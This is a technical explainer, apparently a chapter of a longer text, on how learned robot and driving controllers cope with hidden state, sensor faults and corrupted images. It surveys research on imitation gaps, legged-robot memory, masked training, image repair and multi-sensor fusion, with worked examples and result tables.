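In the tiger problem, a teacher that could see the tiger would open the correct door at once, without listening. Each door is correct half the time, so a student that imitates this teacher but can't see the tiger will open a door at random, which loses 45 points on average. Memory doesn't help, because the student never listens and so has no observations to remember.

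Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student that imitates as well as possible learns the teacher's average behavior over all the states that the student can't distinguish:

π_student(o) = average of π_teacher(s) over all states *s* that give the student the information *o*

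The information *o* may include the student's whole history. If that history identifies the student's state, the average is the teacher's action, and imitation works well. Otherwise, the average can be an action that suits none of the possible states.

In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first is worth 1 point and opens with a fixed code that the agent has to learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, and their positions change in every episode. A teacher that knows the positions always takes the 2 points. A student that imitates the teacher without knowing the positions picks one of the three at random and loses 0.67 points on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. In experiments on this task, pure imitation scored −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it never found the code.

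A student that imitates a better-informed teacher may also fail to learn to look around. For example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and can see only one square ahead in each direction. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows where it is and walks straight there. The student doesn't, so it copies the teacher's average behavior and steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If the ends are 10 squares away, the student takes about 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Picking one direction, walking until the end is in view and turning back if the goal isn't there takes an average of 19.

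The averaging can be harder to spot in a car. Suppose a teacher that can see through the parked van drives at 50 km/h when nobody is behind it and stops when a child is. If a child is there one time in a thousand, a student trained to minimize the squared difference between its speed and the teacher's learns to drive at 49.95 km/h. A careful driver would slow down, or move out a little to see round the van, but the teacher had no reason to do either.

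Weihs and colleagues propose imitating the teacher only where the student could in principle copy it. A second output of the network trains on imitation alone. Wherever that output stays far from the teacher's action, the main training puts less weight on imitation and more on reward. This method scored the full 1 point on the doors. In simulated homes, where the agent had to reach given coordinates, it succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 76.7% for imitation, 79.0% for reward alone and 78.2% for a fixed mixture. When the agent had to find a named object instead, the method ended slightly behind reward alone, at 29.9% compared with 31.6%. All these tasks were simulated, and most involved navigation, where a shortest-path algorithm can serve as the teacher.

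Designers of walking robots have adopted similar precautions. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, trained their student on reward and imitation together. Imitation alone worked on the training terrain but generalized poorly to new terrain, while reward alone made the skills hard to discover. They also withheld the contact state of each part of the robot's body from the teacher, partly because a wider gap between what the teacher and student can observe can harm the student.

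### Walking on touch and memory

The student in Miki and colleagues' system has a gate between vision and memory. A recurrent network first combines proprioception, the features of the height map and its own hidden state into a provisional belief b′. From b′ the controller then calculates a gate value α, between 0 and 1, for each visual feature, and the final belief is

b = g(b′) + α × (visual features)

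where *g* is another small network. If α is near 0, the visual features add nothing directly, and the robot walks on proprioception and whatever the recurrent network has retained.

Earlier rough-terrain controllers largely avoided vision because it often failed outdoors. Compared with one of these, the new controller doubled ANYmal's walking speed to 1.2 m per second. It also reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm high, while the older one began to fail frequently at 20 cm. The robot completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling, close to a hiking planner's estimate of 76 minutes for a person.

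The controlled tests are more informative about memory. Miki and colleagues placed a foam block in front of the robot, which looked solid in the map but gave way underfoot. They decoded the belief to get the estimated ground height. The estimate matched the map at first, dropped when the foot sank, and stayed low after the foot left the foam. With a transparent block that the sensors missed, the estimate rose on contact. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate and climbed the rest. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

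*CAP* (2026) extends the approach to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, that walks with a forward-facing depth camera. One network updates a recurrent state ten times a second from depth images and proprioception. It is trained to reconstruct the clean depth image from a corrupted one. A second network, running fifty times a second, summarizes the last five proprioceptive readings. The controller always receives the outputs of both networks. Training also randomly replaces the visual features with zeros, noise or the features of another simulated robot, to keep the controller from relying on them too much.

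The table gives average success in simulation over stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles.

| Controller | Nearly clean depth | Heavily corrupted depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth images without reconstruction | 91.3% | 47.6% |
| Depth images with terrain reconstruction | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Hard switch between vision and proprioception | 93.6% | 20.1% |
| *CAP* | 99.6% | 97.9% |

The third row makes switching look weaker than it is, because that controller had trained only with mild noise. In a separate comparison, a switching controller given the same training on corrupted images as CAP succeeded in 86.3% of trials under heavy corruption, compared with 97.6% for CAP. Tuning had set the switching controller's threshold so high that it used the proprioceptive branch less than 1% of the time. Most of the difference in the table therefore seems to come from training on corrupted images.

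On the real robot, CAP completed all 20 trials with a clear camera and 19 of 20 with the camera partly covered. With the camera fully covered, it climbed the stairs in all five attempts but failed all 15 attempts on a platform, a gap and a mixed course. The robot can detect a stair by touching it with a foot, but by the time it detects a gap this way, it is already falling.

Memory can also cause errors. In one demonstration, the robot climbed four stairs with its camera covered and reached flat ground. Its recurrent state still corresponded to stairs, so it took another high step before returning to a normal stride. A controller trained without the random replacement of visual features took two extra high steps.

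### Ground that the robot has never seen

Memory can be kept outside the controller. Zhang and colleagues gave ANYmal and a two-legged robot an explicit map, in which each square has an estimated height and an uncertainty. A small network estimates terrain heights from each depth image, including those hidden from the camera, with a variance for each. The system then merges these estimates into the map. The controller's *attention-based map encoder* weighs parts of the map by their relevance to the next movement, given the overall terrain and the robot's posture.

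The merging rule avoids a mistake that is easy to make with memory. Averaging suits independent readings, but ten guesses about the same hidden spot rest on nearly the same evidence, so their agreement shouldn't increase confidence. The map therefore keeps either the old estimate or the new one, and chooses the new one with probability

p = (1 ÷ new variance) ÷ (1 ÷ new variance + 1 ÷ old variance)

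If the variances are equal, each estimate has a 50% chance, and the variance stays the same whichever one the map keeps. (Before this choice, the rule raises any new variance below half the old one to that level, so one overconfident guess can't take over, and it rejects estimates that are much less certain.)

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues then removed some points from the depth data and replaced others with random ones, at rates above the 15% and 2% used in training. Success rates didn't drop, and sometimes rose slightly. They attribute this to the robot moving more conservatively when missing points leave more of the map uncertain. They did not report speed or clearance, which would have tested this explanation, but it is consistent with their finding that a student without the uncertainty values did worse on unfamiliar terrain.

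Disabling the upper of ANYmal's two front cameras was more serious. The robot still managed most terrains without retraining, but it struggled to climb high obstacles. When points are missing at random, the network can estimate the height from neighbouring points, but losing a camera removes a whole viewpoint, so the map may never include the top of a high platform.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a recurrent network that predicts the whole map from past images. It scored better than their own method on the training terrains, but in one test, when a high platform came into view, it predicted flat ground under the robot's feet where there was none. The robot misstepped and could not recover. Zhang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the training terrains for climbing up had nearly flat floors in front.

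The recurrent design may not fully explain its weaker results. On four unfamiliar terrains, it averaged 0.085 on a score that combines accuracy with estimated uncertainty (lower is better), while the paper's own method averaged 0.046. But the paper's method had also trained on extra random shapes. Without them, it scored 0.088, so the variety of the training terrain seems to explain most of the difference.

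### Inference or habit?

A controller can reasonably predict a floor because there usually is one. A belief also starts from what is common, and after three stairs a fourth is likely. Inference differs from habit in whether the controller gives up the usual guess when the evidence contradicts it, and in how its confidence changes as the evidence gets older.

ANYmal passes a test close to the one for inference in the first section. The map showed the foam as equally solid before and after the robot stepped on it, but the decoded height changed, so the controller must have retained information from the foot's contact with the foam.

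However, training required the student's hidden state to contain the terrain, so decoding the terrain from it is unsurprising and doesn't prove that the controller uses this information to move the legs. A stronger test would alter the hidden state directly and check whether the gait changes. CAP's extra high step is an accidental version of that test. The robot lifted its foot on flat ground with its camera covered, most likely because its hidden state still held information about the stairs. This suggests that the controller acts on its memory and that the memory can be wrong.

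Faults that last longer than any in training would also help to separate the two. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used the same failure probabilities for training and evaluation, so a network could have done well by learning to fill in one or two missing steps. CAP's training on gaps, platforms and hurdles limited complete loss of the depth image to 5% of a 20-second episode, or one second. An experimenter could let the robot see a gap and then cover the camera for 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 seconds. If the controller keeps track of its own movement towards the gap, its success should fall gradually as the error in its estimated position grows. A learned habit would be more likely to fail soon after one second. A transformer would also fail suddenly when its buffer ran out, so the experimenter would have to choose durations shorter than the buffer.

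A controller that maintained a belief about the ground would become less certain of it the longer the ground went unseen, and would act accordingly. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their controller uses uncertainty only implicitly. At a narrow cliff edge, where the map is empty, it acts as if the surface continues, and the robot may step off and fall. They suggest that a future version could probe doubtful ground with a foot. A teacher with an exact map would never demonstrate probing, so the student would have to learn it from reward or from a teacher with less information.

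## Can a network learn to extract what matters from corrupted inputs?

A controller can use memory in place of a useless sensor reading, but many readings are only damaged. A person can usually recognize a cup in a noisy photograph, and a network may be able to learn to do the same. Engineers have tried several ways to train networks to do this, each based on a different assumption.

| Approach | What training does | What has to be true |
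|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Pairs damaged inputs with the right action | Real damage resembles the training damage and doesn't change the right action |
| Masking | Hides random subsets of the sensors | The remaining sensors are enough, and the controller receives word of which have failed |
| Task-relevant features | Keeps what predicts reward and future states | The training data reveal what matters |
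| Repair | Teaches a separate network to turn damaged images into clean ones | The rest of the image and past experience determine what is missing |

### Training on random damage

*Domain randomisation* randomly varies properties of a simulator during training, such as textures, friction or sensor errors, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range of variation. *Data augmentation* similarly alters recorded images. Both minimise the average error over all the variations, and this average can hide worse performance on some of them.

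The distance filter from the first section shows how much accuracy a controller can lose when it can't tell clear air from fog. Suppose clear air (a sensor deviation of 1 m) and fog (6 m) are equally common in training. The best single weight on a reading is then 4 ÷ (4 + 18.5), or about 0.18, where 18.5 is the average of the two sensor variances. With this weight, the typical error in fog is 1.96 m, almost as good as the 1.90 m of a filter with the right setting. In clear air it is 1.65 m, nearly twice the 0.89 m that the right setting would give.

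A controller that can estimate how noisy its input is can use a different weight for each noise level and avoid most of this loss in performance. Noise is usually visible in camera images, which may be why RobustVLA, the robot-arm model trained on the faults that most degraded its performance, lost only half a point on clean images.

Faults outside the training range are a bigger problem. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *StableVLA* that augmentation tends to make a network memorise particular noise patterns. They did not test this by training their own baseline on altered images, but RobustVLA gained only four points against unfamiliar forces, which is consistent with their claim.

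### Hiding sensors at random

Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, prepared robots for sensor failures by hiding some sensors during training. Their encoder joins the readings of the robot's body sensors into one list and adds a flag for each sensor, 1 if it works and 0 if it has failed. Without the flag, a missing joint angle would look like an angle of zero. A small network turns this list into a vector, and a separate image network turns each camera stream into another. A transformer then combines the vectors as a set with no fixed order, so the encoder can leave out a failed camera.

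The masking rule selects a random number of the M sensors, from 1 to M − 1, and hides each selected sensor with probability *p*. At least one sensor therefore always remains, and on average the rule hides a fraction *p*/2 of all M sensors.

On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with seven sensors, ordinary controllers scored 900 to 950 when all the sensors worked. When one sensor failed and its reading became zero, the score depended heavily on which one, and could be 5 to 20 times as high after the mildest failure as after the worst. Adding a separate network that estimated the missing value from the previous ten states narrowed this range and raised the average score, but masked training did better on both. Skand and colleagues suspect that estimation errors compound, because a wrong estimate moves the robot into unfamiliar states where the next estimate is worse.

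They also tested simulated robot arms with four camera streams, colour and depth from each of two viewpoints. With only one stream left, the masked controllers kept about 70% to 80% of their normal performance. On the pick-and-place tasks, the same encoder without masking did uniformly badly, so its flexible design alone was not enough.

The tests on a real two-legged robot, Cassie, are the most persuasive. It had to walk 2.43 m, which should take 9.7 seconds at the commanded speed, and turn a full circle, which should take 24 seconds. The table gives the average time over two trials, in seconds.

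| Failed sensors | Ordinary, walk | Masked, walk | Ordinary, turn | Masked, turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 | 8.1 | 32.5 | 26.9 |
| Left shin | Failed | 9.3 | Failed | 25.2 |
| Right shin | Failed | 9.2 | Failed | 25.4 |
| Both shins | Failed | 8.7 | Failed | 25.4 |
| All four | Failed | 7.7 | Failed | 25.4 |

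With all four sensors out, Cassie stayed upright under the masked controller but walked about 27% faster than commanded. The robot therefore doesn't need those four sensors to walk. Skand and colleagues never hid any sensor that the motors' own control depends on. They also didn't test a controller trained without the four sensors from the start, which might have walked just as well.

The method relies on the flags being correct. Masked training does not prepare the controller for a shin sensor that sticks at a plausible angle while its flag stays at 1. Skand and colleagues state this assumption and leave detecting failures to other work. Masking also lengthened training by an average of 72% for the controllers that plan with a learned model, or 27% excluding Walker.

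Other studies report similar results in less detail. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) applied an earlier method, Sensor Dropout, to driving. It slightly lowered final performance but helped the controller cope with failures. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) hid 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of a four-legged robot's readings in each of two training stages. A controller trained without masking performed very well with complete readings but poorly when some were missing. The masking rate in the second stage mattered more, probably because the robot was then acting on its own output and experiencing the consequences of its errors.

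Masking can also simulate long outages, unlike the brief ones in the memory experiments of the previous section. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) gave each road sensor a 0.1% chance of failing and a 0.5% chance of recovering at each step. Each outage therefore lasted 200 steps on average, and a sensor was out a sixth of the time. In another test, a sensor or group of sensors read zero for two hours. The signal controller became fairly robust to failures when its training included them.

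### Keeping only what affects reward

Most of a camera image has no bearing on what a robot should do. *Bisimulation*, an idea that computer scientists first developed for comparing processes, gives an exact meaning to "no bearing". Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. A graded version measures the distance between two states:

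d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

*R* is the reward and *P* is the distribution of next states. *W* is the smallest average distance, measured by *d* itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The best achievable rewards from two states differ by at most *d*. A network can learn features whose distances match *d*, so that it ignores clouds but distinguishes a red light from a green one.

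Bisimulation has two weaknesses when a sensor is poor. If the training data contain almost no reward, nearly all states count as equivalent, and a network that gives every image the same features satisfies the objective. The definition also compares true states, but different states can produce the same camera image, such as a parked van with or without a child hidden behind it.

Training a network to keep only what affects the reward or the movement of traffic may also remove evidence of a fault. A little dirt on the lens affects neither, so the network may discard it.

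Many later methods keep the aim without computing *d*. TD-MPC2, the reinforcement-learning method behind most of Skand and colleagues' controllers, trains features to predict the next features, the reward and the total future reward, without reconstructing the image. Skand and colleagues compared it with a variant that also had to reconstruct the missing camera images, and their own controllers' average success rate was nearly twice the variant's. The two may also use different encoders, so reconstruction may not explain the whole gap.

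In the previous section, though, reconstructing clean depth images helped a humanoid walk with a corrupted camera. This is probably because almost everything in a depth image of the ground is relevant to where the robot steps, while most of a colour image of a kitchen is irrelevant to grasping an object.

Robots that learn from demonstrations have no reward to guide the choice of features. *TransMASK* (2026) instead learns weights that multiply the parts of the observed state and favour those relevant to the demonstrated actions. It notes that standard imitation can rely on clutter, and reports performance drops of at least 45% as a result. But demonstrations can only reveal whether a feature matters if that feature varies between them. If a cup always stood beside the same red box, for example, the recordings would not show which of the two the arm should follow.

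### Filtering noise without training on it

Fu and colleagues tried to make a vision-language-action model robust through its structure alone. Such a model usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a *projector* and a language model. The encoder describes each image patch by a list of numbers called channels, and the projector converts these lists into a form the language model accepts. They found that much of the damage from noisy images appeared at the projector.

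Their replacement follows the *information bottleneck* principle, which seeks a representation *Z* that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; S)

*X* is the encoder's output, *S* is the content that matters for the task, and *I* is mutual information. The representation should keep little of the input overall but as much as possible of *S*, with β setting the balance. Fu and colleagues use the principle to motivate a module that works in four steps:

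1. Measure how strongly each pair of channels varies together across the image.
2. Convert each result into a gate between 0 and 1, using a sigmoid (an S-shaped function).
3. Transform the features with a small network and mix the channels according to the gates.
4. Add a weighted copy of the result to the output of an ordinary projector, which preserves fine detail.

Random noise varies independently of the objects in the scene, so its gates should be near 0. In the module's published formula, however, two uncorrelated channels get a gate of 0.5, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The derivation includes an offset that could lower the gate, but the published formula does not include it. The explanation is therefore less well supported than the measured success rates.

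Fu and colleagues trained the resulting model, StableVLA, with mild cropping and colour changes but none of the test corruptions. They tested it on four sets of LIBERO tasks, under 18 or 19 kinds of corruption at the three highest of five severity levels. The table averages their results over the four sets. VLA-Adapter is the model that StableVLA modifies.

| Model | No fault | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
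|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 97% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96% | 77% | 58% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 86% | 75% | 59% |
| OpenVLA | 70% | 30% | 19% | 10% |

The new projector raised average success under corruption from 58.5% to 79.1% without reducing success on clean images. This is good evidence that a model can tolerate some faults that were absent from its training, though the size of the gain depends on the fault.

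| Corruption | StableVLA, level 3 | StableVLA, level 5 | VLA-Adapter, level 5 | π0.5, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Gaussian blur | 81% | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 74% | 37% | 11% | 5% |
| Motion blur | 87% | 37% | 13% | 18% |
| Fog | 92% | 82% | 38% | 78% |
| Splashes | 95% | 92% | 48% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 96% | 64% | 13% | 88% |
| JPEG compression | 95% | 91% | 90% | 95% |
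| Elastic distortion | 82% | 51% | 32% | 90% |

StableVLA still almost always fails on LIBERO's longest tasks when blur is strongest, succeeding 1% of the time with motion blur and 3% with Gaussian blur. On a second benchmark, CALVIN, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, its advantage over VLA-Adapter nearly disappears. At level 5 it completes 1.51 tasks on average, compared with 1.44 for VLA-Adapter, and it does worse in frost (2.64 against 3.37) and snow (1.62 against 2.73).

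Filtering can also discard detail that the task requires. Without the ordinary projector alongside it, the filter lowered the CALVIN score on clean images from 4.17 tasks to 1.64, although it barely lowered the score on LIBERO. Fu and colleagues chose how often to switch off the ordinary projector during training separately for each set of tasks, so an engineer would have to tune that rate again for a new task.

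They then tested a real two-armed robot on four tasks, smearing oil on the camera lens in some trials and putting a plastic cover over it in others. Most robustness studies don't include physical faults like these. Fu and colleagues report how far each model's score fell from its clean score, and StableVLA's fell least on average in every task. The table converts their figures into average success rates.

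| Model | Clean lens | Digital noise | Digital blur | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 60% | 33% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| VLA-Adapter | 58% | 8% | 23% | 35% | 20% |
| π0.5 | 83% | 21% | 57% | 63% | 53% |

StableVLA clearly outperforms VLA-Adapter when the lens is dirty. But π0.5, which had far more pre-training, completed at least as many tasks with oil or plastic on the lens because it started from a higher score. A smaller drop is a poor reason to choose a controller that succeeds less often both before and after the fault. Each figure in the last two columns comes from only 40 trials, so the differences between StableVLA and π0.5 could be chance.

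### Repairing the image first

A repair network restores camera images before they reach a trained controller, so the controller doesn't need retraining. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) built one called the Corruption Restoration Transformer in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*. They recorded one successful run of each task in the LIBERO-10 and Meta-World benchmarks and artificially corrupted every frame. They then trained a separate network for each benchmark to recover the original images, using 48,660 image pairs in total.

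Training combines three penalties. The average absolute difference between repaired and original pixels has the largest weight, 10, and a penalty for differences in local structure has a weight of 1. The third penalty, with a weight of 0.05, comes from a second network that learns to tell repaired images from real ones. This penalty pushes the repair network towards sharp images, because penalizing pixel differences alone tends to produce blurry ones.

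The table gives success rates in per cent, without and with repair.

| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
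| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

Repair restored almost all of the performance that π0.5 had lost to the black lines. Under Gaussian noise, it lowered the success rate by 8 points, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this result among the recoveries in their text. SmolVLA, a smaller model, gained much less from repair and lost 10 or 11 points on clean images. The researchers suggest that it is less robust to the slight changes that repair makes to an undamaged image.

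They consider this tradeoff well worth making, but that depends on how often the camera is faulty. If the five faults are equally likely, constant repair improves π0.5's overall results once about 3% of runs have a fault. For SmolVLA, the threshold is about 52% on Meta-World and 88% on LIBERO. If a camera is dirty half the time, cleaning it is more useful than adding a repair network. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues propose switching the repair on only when the system detects damage, but they did not test this.

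Zhang and colleagues did test this with a simpler kind of repair in the LIBERO-MAX study of faults that begin mid-task. They took 300 cases in which heavy noise and black patches suddenly appeared in the images given to the model X-VLA. They ran each case with no repair, constant repair and gated repair, both with and without the fault, for a total of 1,800 runs. The repair fills black patches from the surrounding pixels and smooths the noise while preserving edges, and it needs no training. Gated repair runs only when the estimated noise reaches 12 on the 0–255 brightness scale or black patches cover at least 3.5% of the image.

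| Strategy | Change without the fault (95% interval) | Change with the fault (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant repair | +1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) | +6.7 points (2.3 to 11.0) |
| Gated repair | +0.3 points (−1.0 to 1.7) | +7.0 points (3.0 to 11.3) |

With the fault, gated repair raised the success rate from 41% to 48%. It turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. The gain was similar for the milder fault (53% to 61%) and the stronger one (28% to 35%). Even with repair, the success rate in the faulted runs stayed 19 points below that in the undisturbed runs.

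The gate worked well, opening for 1.4% of the images in undisturbed runs and for every new image after the fault. But the experiment did not show that gated repair leads to more successes than constant repair. This repair did no measurable harm to clean images, so a gate had little to prevent. SmolVLA with the restoration transformer would be a better test. The gate also detects only nearly black, nearly rectangular patches, which suits the benchmark's artificial damage but would miss brown mud.

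### A clean picture of an empty road

Repairing an image, like any other processing, can't add information about the scene, so anything new in the repaired image comes from what the network learned from other images. Repair raised π0.5's success rate from 2% to 87%, so the striped images must still have contained most of what the tasks required, and the model must have failed because it could not use them.

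The black square is a different case because it hides the middle of the workspace, where the objects usually are. The repair network had trained on frames from the same ten tasks, so it could fill the hole with what normally belongs there, which works as long as the scene is normal. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues did not test scenes where an object had moved or disappeared behind the square, and they tested only the kinds of faults used in training.

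A network trained to restore corrupted images can erase real obstacles. Suppose dirt hides a stretch of road, and an obstacle stands there in 50 of 1,000 images that otherwise look the same. For each hidden pixel, the median colour gives the smallest average absolute error, and here the median is the colour of clear road. A network trained only to minimise that error would therefore show an empty road in all 1,000 images. Training on squared error would instead produce the average, in which the obstacle appears as a faint trace at 5% strength. A penalty for unrealistic images discourages such traces, even though the trace is the only sign that something might be there.

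A controller with a correct belief would still assign a 5% chance to an obstacle, and it should stop if a crash is more than 19 times as bad as a needless stop. The repaired image shows no sign of this risk, since it looks like a clear road seen through a clean lens.

One remedy would be to pass on an uncertainty value for each repaired region, as the terrain map in the previous section stored a variance for each square of unseen ground. Image-quality checks also must use the original image, as the LIBERO-MAX gate does, because a good repair removes the visible signs of the fault.

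## When does a second kind of sensor help?

A repaired image can't show an obstacle that the camera never recorded, but a different kind of sensor may have detected it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so it can find a parked car on an unlit road where the camera image is nearly black. Combining readings from several sensors, called *sensor fusion*, helps most when the sensors fail at different times. Whether they do depends on how each one works.

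### Darkness, glare, fog, rain and dust

| Sensor | Darkness | Glare | Fog | Rain | Dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dim, noisy images | Washed-out areas | Contrast fades with distance | Drops on the lens bend and block light | Dirty lens, hidden objects |
| Lidar | Little effect | Strong light can swamp the detector | Short range, false echoes | Weaker echoes | Dust clouds hide what is behind them |
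| Radar | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Some loss in heavy rain | Little effect |
| Thermal camera | Little effect | Little effect, unless it faces the sun | Sees further than a camera in thin fog, but not in dense fog | Wet surfaces look alike | Sees through thin dust |
| Inertial sensor | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Radar uses radio waves, and *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that fog and other scattering media generally affect it less than they affect lidar. Radar's main weakness is that it gives a much coarser outline of objects. The inertial sensor has a perfect row because it measures only the machine's own acceleration and rotation. It can't detect an obstacle, and its errors accumulate. If its acceleration reading is too high by 0.05 m/s², the estimated position is off by 2.5 m after ten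 seconds.

The table is qualitative, but *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) measured how fog shortens lidar's range. In a fog chamber, a person carried a board away from four scanners until they could no longer detect it. When visibility was below 40 m, the scanners stopped detecting the board well before 25 m, even though it reflected 90% of the light. A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 25 m only if it is travelling at about 42 km/h or less. The measured distances are upper limits, because the board was wet and always faced the scanner. Droplets close to the scanners also produced a cloud of false echoes.

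As fog thickens, lidar loses dark objects before bright ones. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), the lidar could barely detect a board 15 m away that reflected 5% of the light when visibility was 40 m, but it did detect the board when visibility was 80 m. Newer scanners may have a longer range than the ones in these tests.

### A second opinion on the lane

In the earlier example, a lane is equally likely to be free or blocked, and a car whose sensor errs 10% of the time makes the right choice 90% of the time. Suppose the car gets a second sensor with the same error rate and independent errors. Both sensors are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They disagree in the remaining 18%, where the car can do no better than toss a coin. If it has to choose every time, it is right in 81% + 9% = 90% of cases, the same as with one sensor.

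A second sensor helps if the car is allowed to hold back when the two disagree. They agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong in only 1.2% of cases (1 ÷ 82). If a right choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0, holding back during a disagreement is better than choosing if it scores more than 0.5. A third independent sensor helps even a car that must always choose, because a majority vote of the three is right 97.2% of the time.

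These figures depend on independence. Suppose fog makes two of the sensors wrong together 5% of the time, and they otherwise behave as before.

| Sensors | Right if the car must choose | All agree | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 90% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Two, fog affects both | 85.5% | 83% | 7.2% |
| Three, independent | 97.2% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Three, fog affects two | 92.3% | 70% | 0.9% |
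| Three, fog affects all | 92.3% | 74% | 6.9% |

Fog makes agreement between the two sensors six times less reliable, but they agree about as often as before. A check for conflicts between them would therefore miss this common-cause failure.

Adding a radar that works in fog does not make a majority vote more accurate, because the two fogged sensors outvote it. The vote is right 92.3% of the time whether or not fog affects the third sensor. The radar is more useful as a veto. If the car acts only when all three sensors agree, the radar lowers the error rate when the car acts from 7.2% to 0.9%, but raises the share of the time it holds back from 17% to 30%.

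### Early, middle and late fusion

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages at which a detection system can fuse sensor data. *Early fusion* combines the data close to the input, for example by labelling each lidar point with what the camera shows at that spot. A corrupted image then mislabels the points before the detector processes them. *Middle fusion* uses separate networks to turn each sensor's data into features, then combines the features, often on a shared overhead map of the scene. *Late fusion* gives each sensor its own detector and merges the resulting lists of objects. If one detector fails, the system still has the other's list, but it may miss an object that neither sensor detects clearly on its own.

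All of these designs need a way to weight the sensors. If a camera and a lidar measure the gap to the car ahead with independent errors of 1 m each, their average has an error of 0.7 m. If fog raises the lidar's error to 6 m but doesn't affect the camera's, the plain average has an error of 3 m, three times the error of the camera alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its squared error, as a Kalman filter does, would keep the error at 0.99 m.

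That requires a current estimate of how reliable each sensor is. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* that existing driving networks base their fusion weights on the content of the features, not on the physical reliability of the sensor readings.

### Losing a whole sensor

A detector that fuses two sensors can also perform worse than one that never had the second sensor. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives with six cameras and a lidar. The table gives *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects of each type in the right place and penalizes false detections.

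| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar covers only the front 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 20.3 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 | 21.2 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 22.0 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 |

Four of the six detectors find almost nothing without lidar, even though all six cameras still work. DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scores 34.9, so the images contain plenty of usable information.

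The likely cause is that every training example includes data from both sensors. Because lidar always gives accurate distances, training does little to make the network learn to estimate them from images, and it never penalizes the network for depending on lidar. TransFusion depends on lidar by design, because it draws its initial candidate objects from the lidar points alone.

Dropping whole sensors at random during training removes much of this dependence. CMT trains this way, as do the masked controllers in the previous section, and it keeps more than half its score without lidar. MoME, the design by Park and colleagues, adds separate experts. One decoder (the part of the network that turns features into detected objects) uses only lidar features, another only camera features, and a third uses both. Training has two stages:

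1. All three decoders learn to detect objects while both sensors work.
2. The decoders stay fixed while a router learns to choose among them for each candidate object. The researchers remove the lidar in a third of the examples and the cameras in another third. The router must pick the camera decoder when the lidar is missing, the lidar decoder when the cameras are missing, and the joint decoder otherwise.

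The router uses only features near the candidate object, so it can route different parts of the scene to different decoders. This helps most when the lidar covers only the front, where MoME beats CMT by 6.7 points. Without any lidar, the difference is 4.2 points. CMT already scores 38.3 without lidar, so random dropping probably accounts for most of the improvement over the four detectors that collapse.

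Park and colleagues also tried keeping the separate decoders but choosing whichever gave the most confident answer. The score with both sensors working fell from 70.3 to 33.4, because the decoders' confidence values were not comparable.

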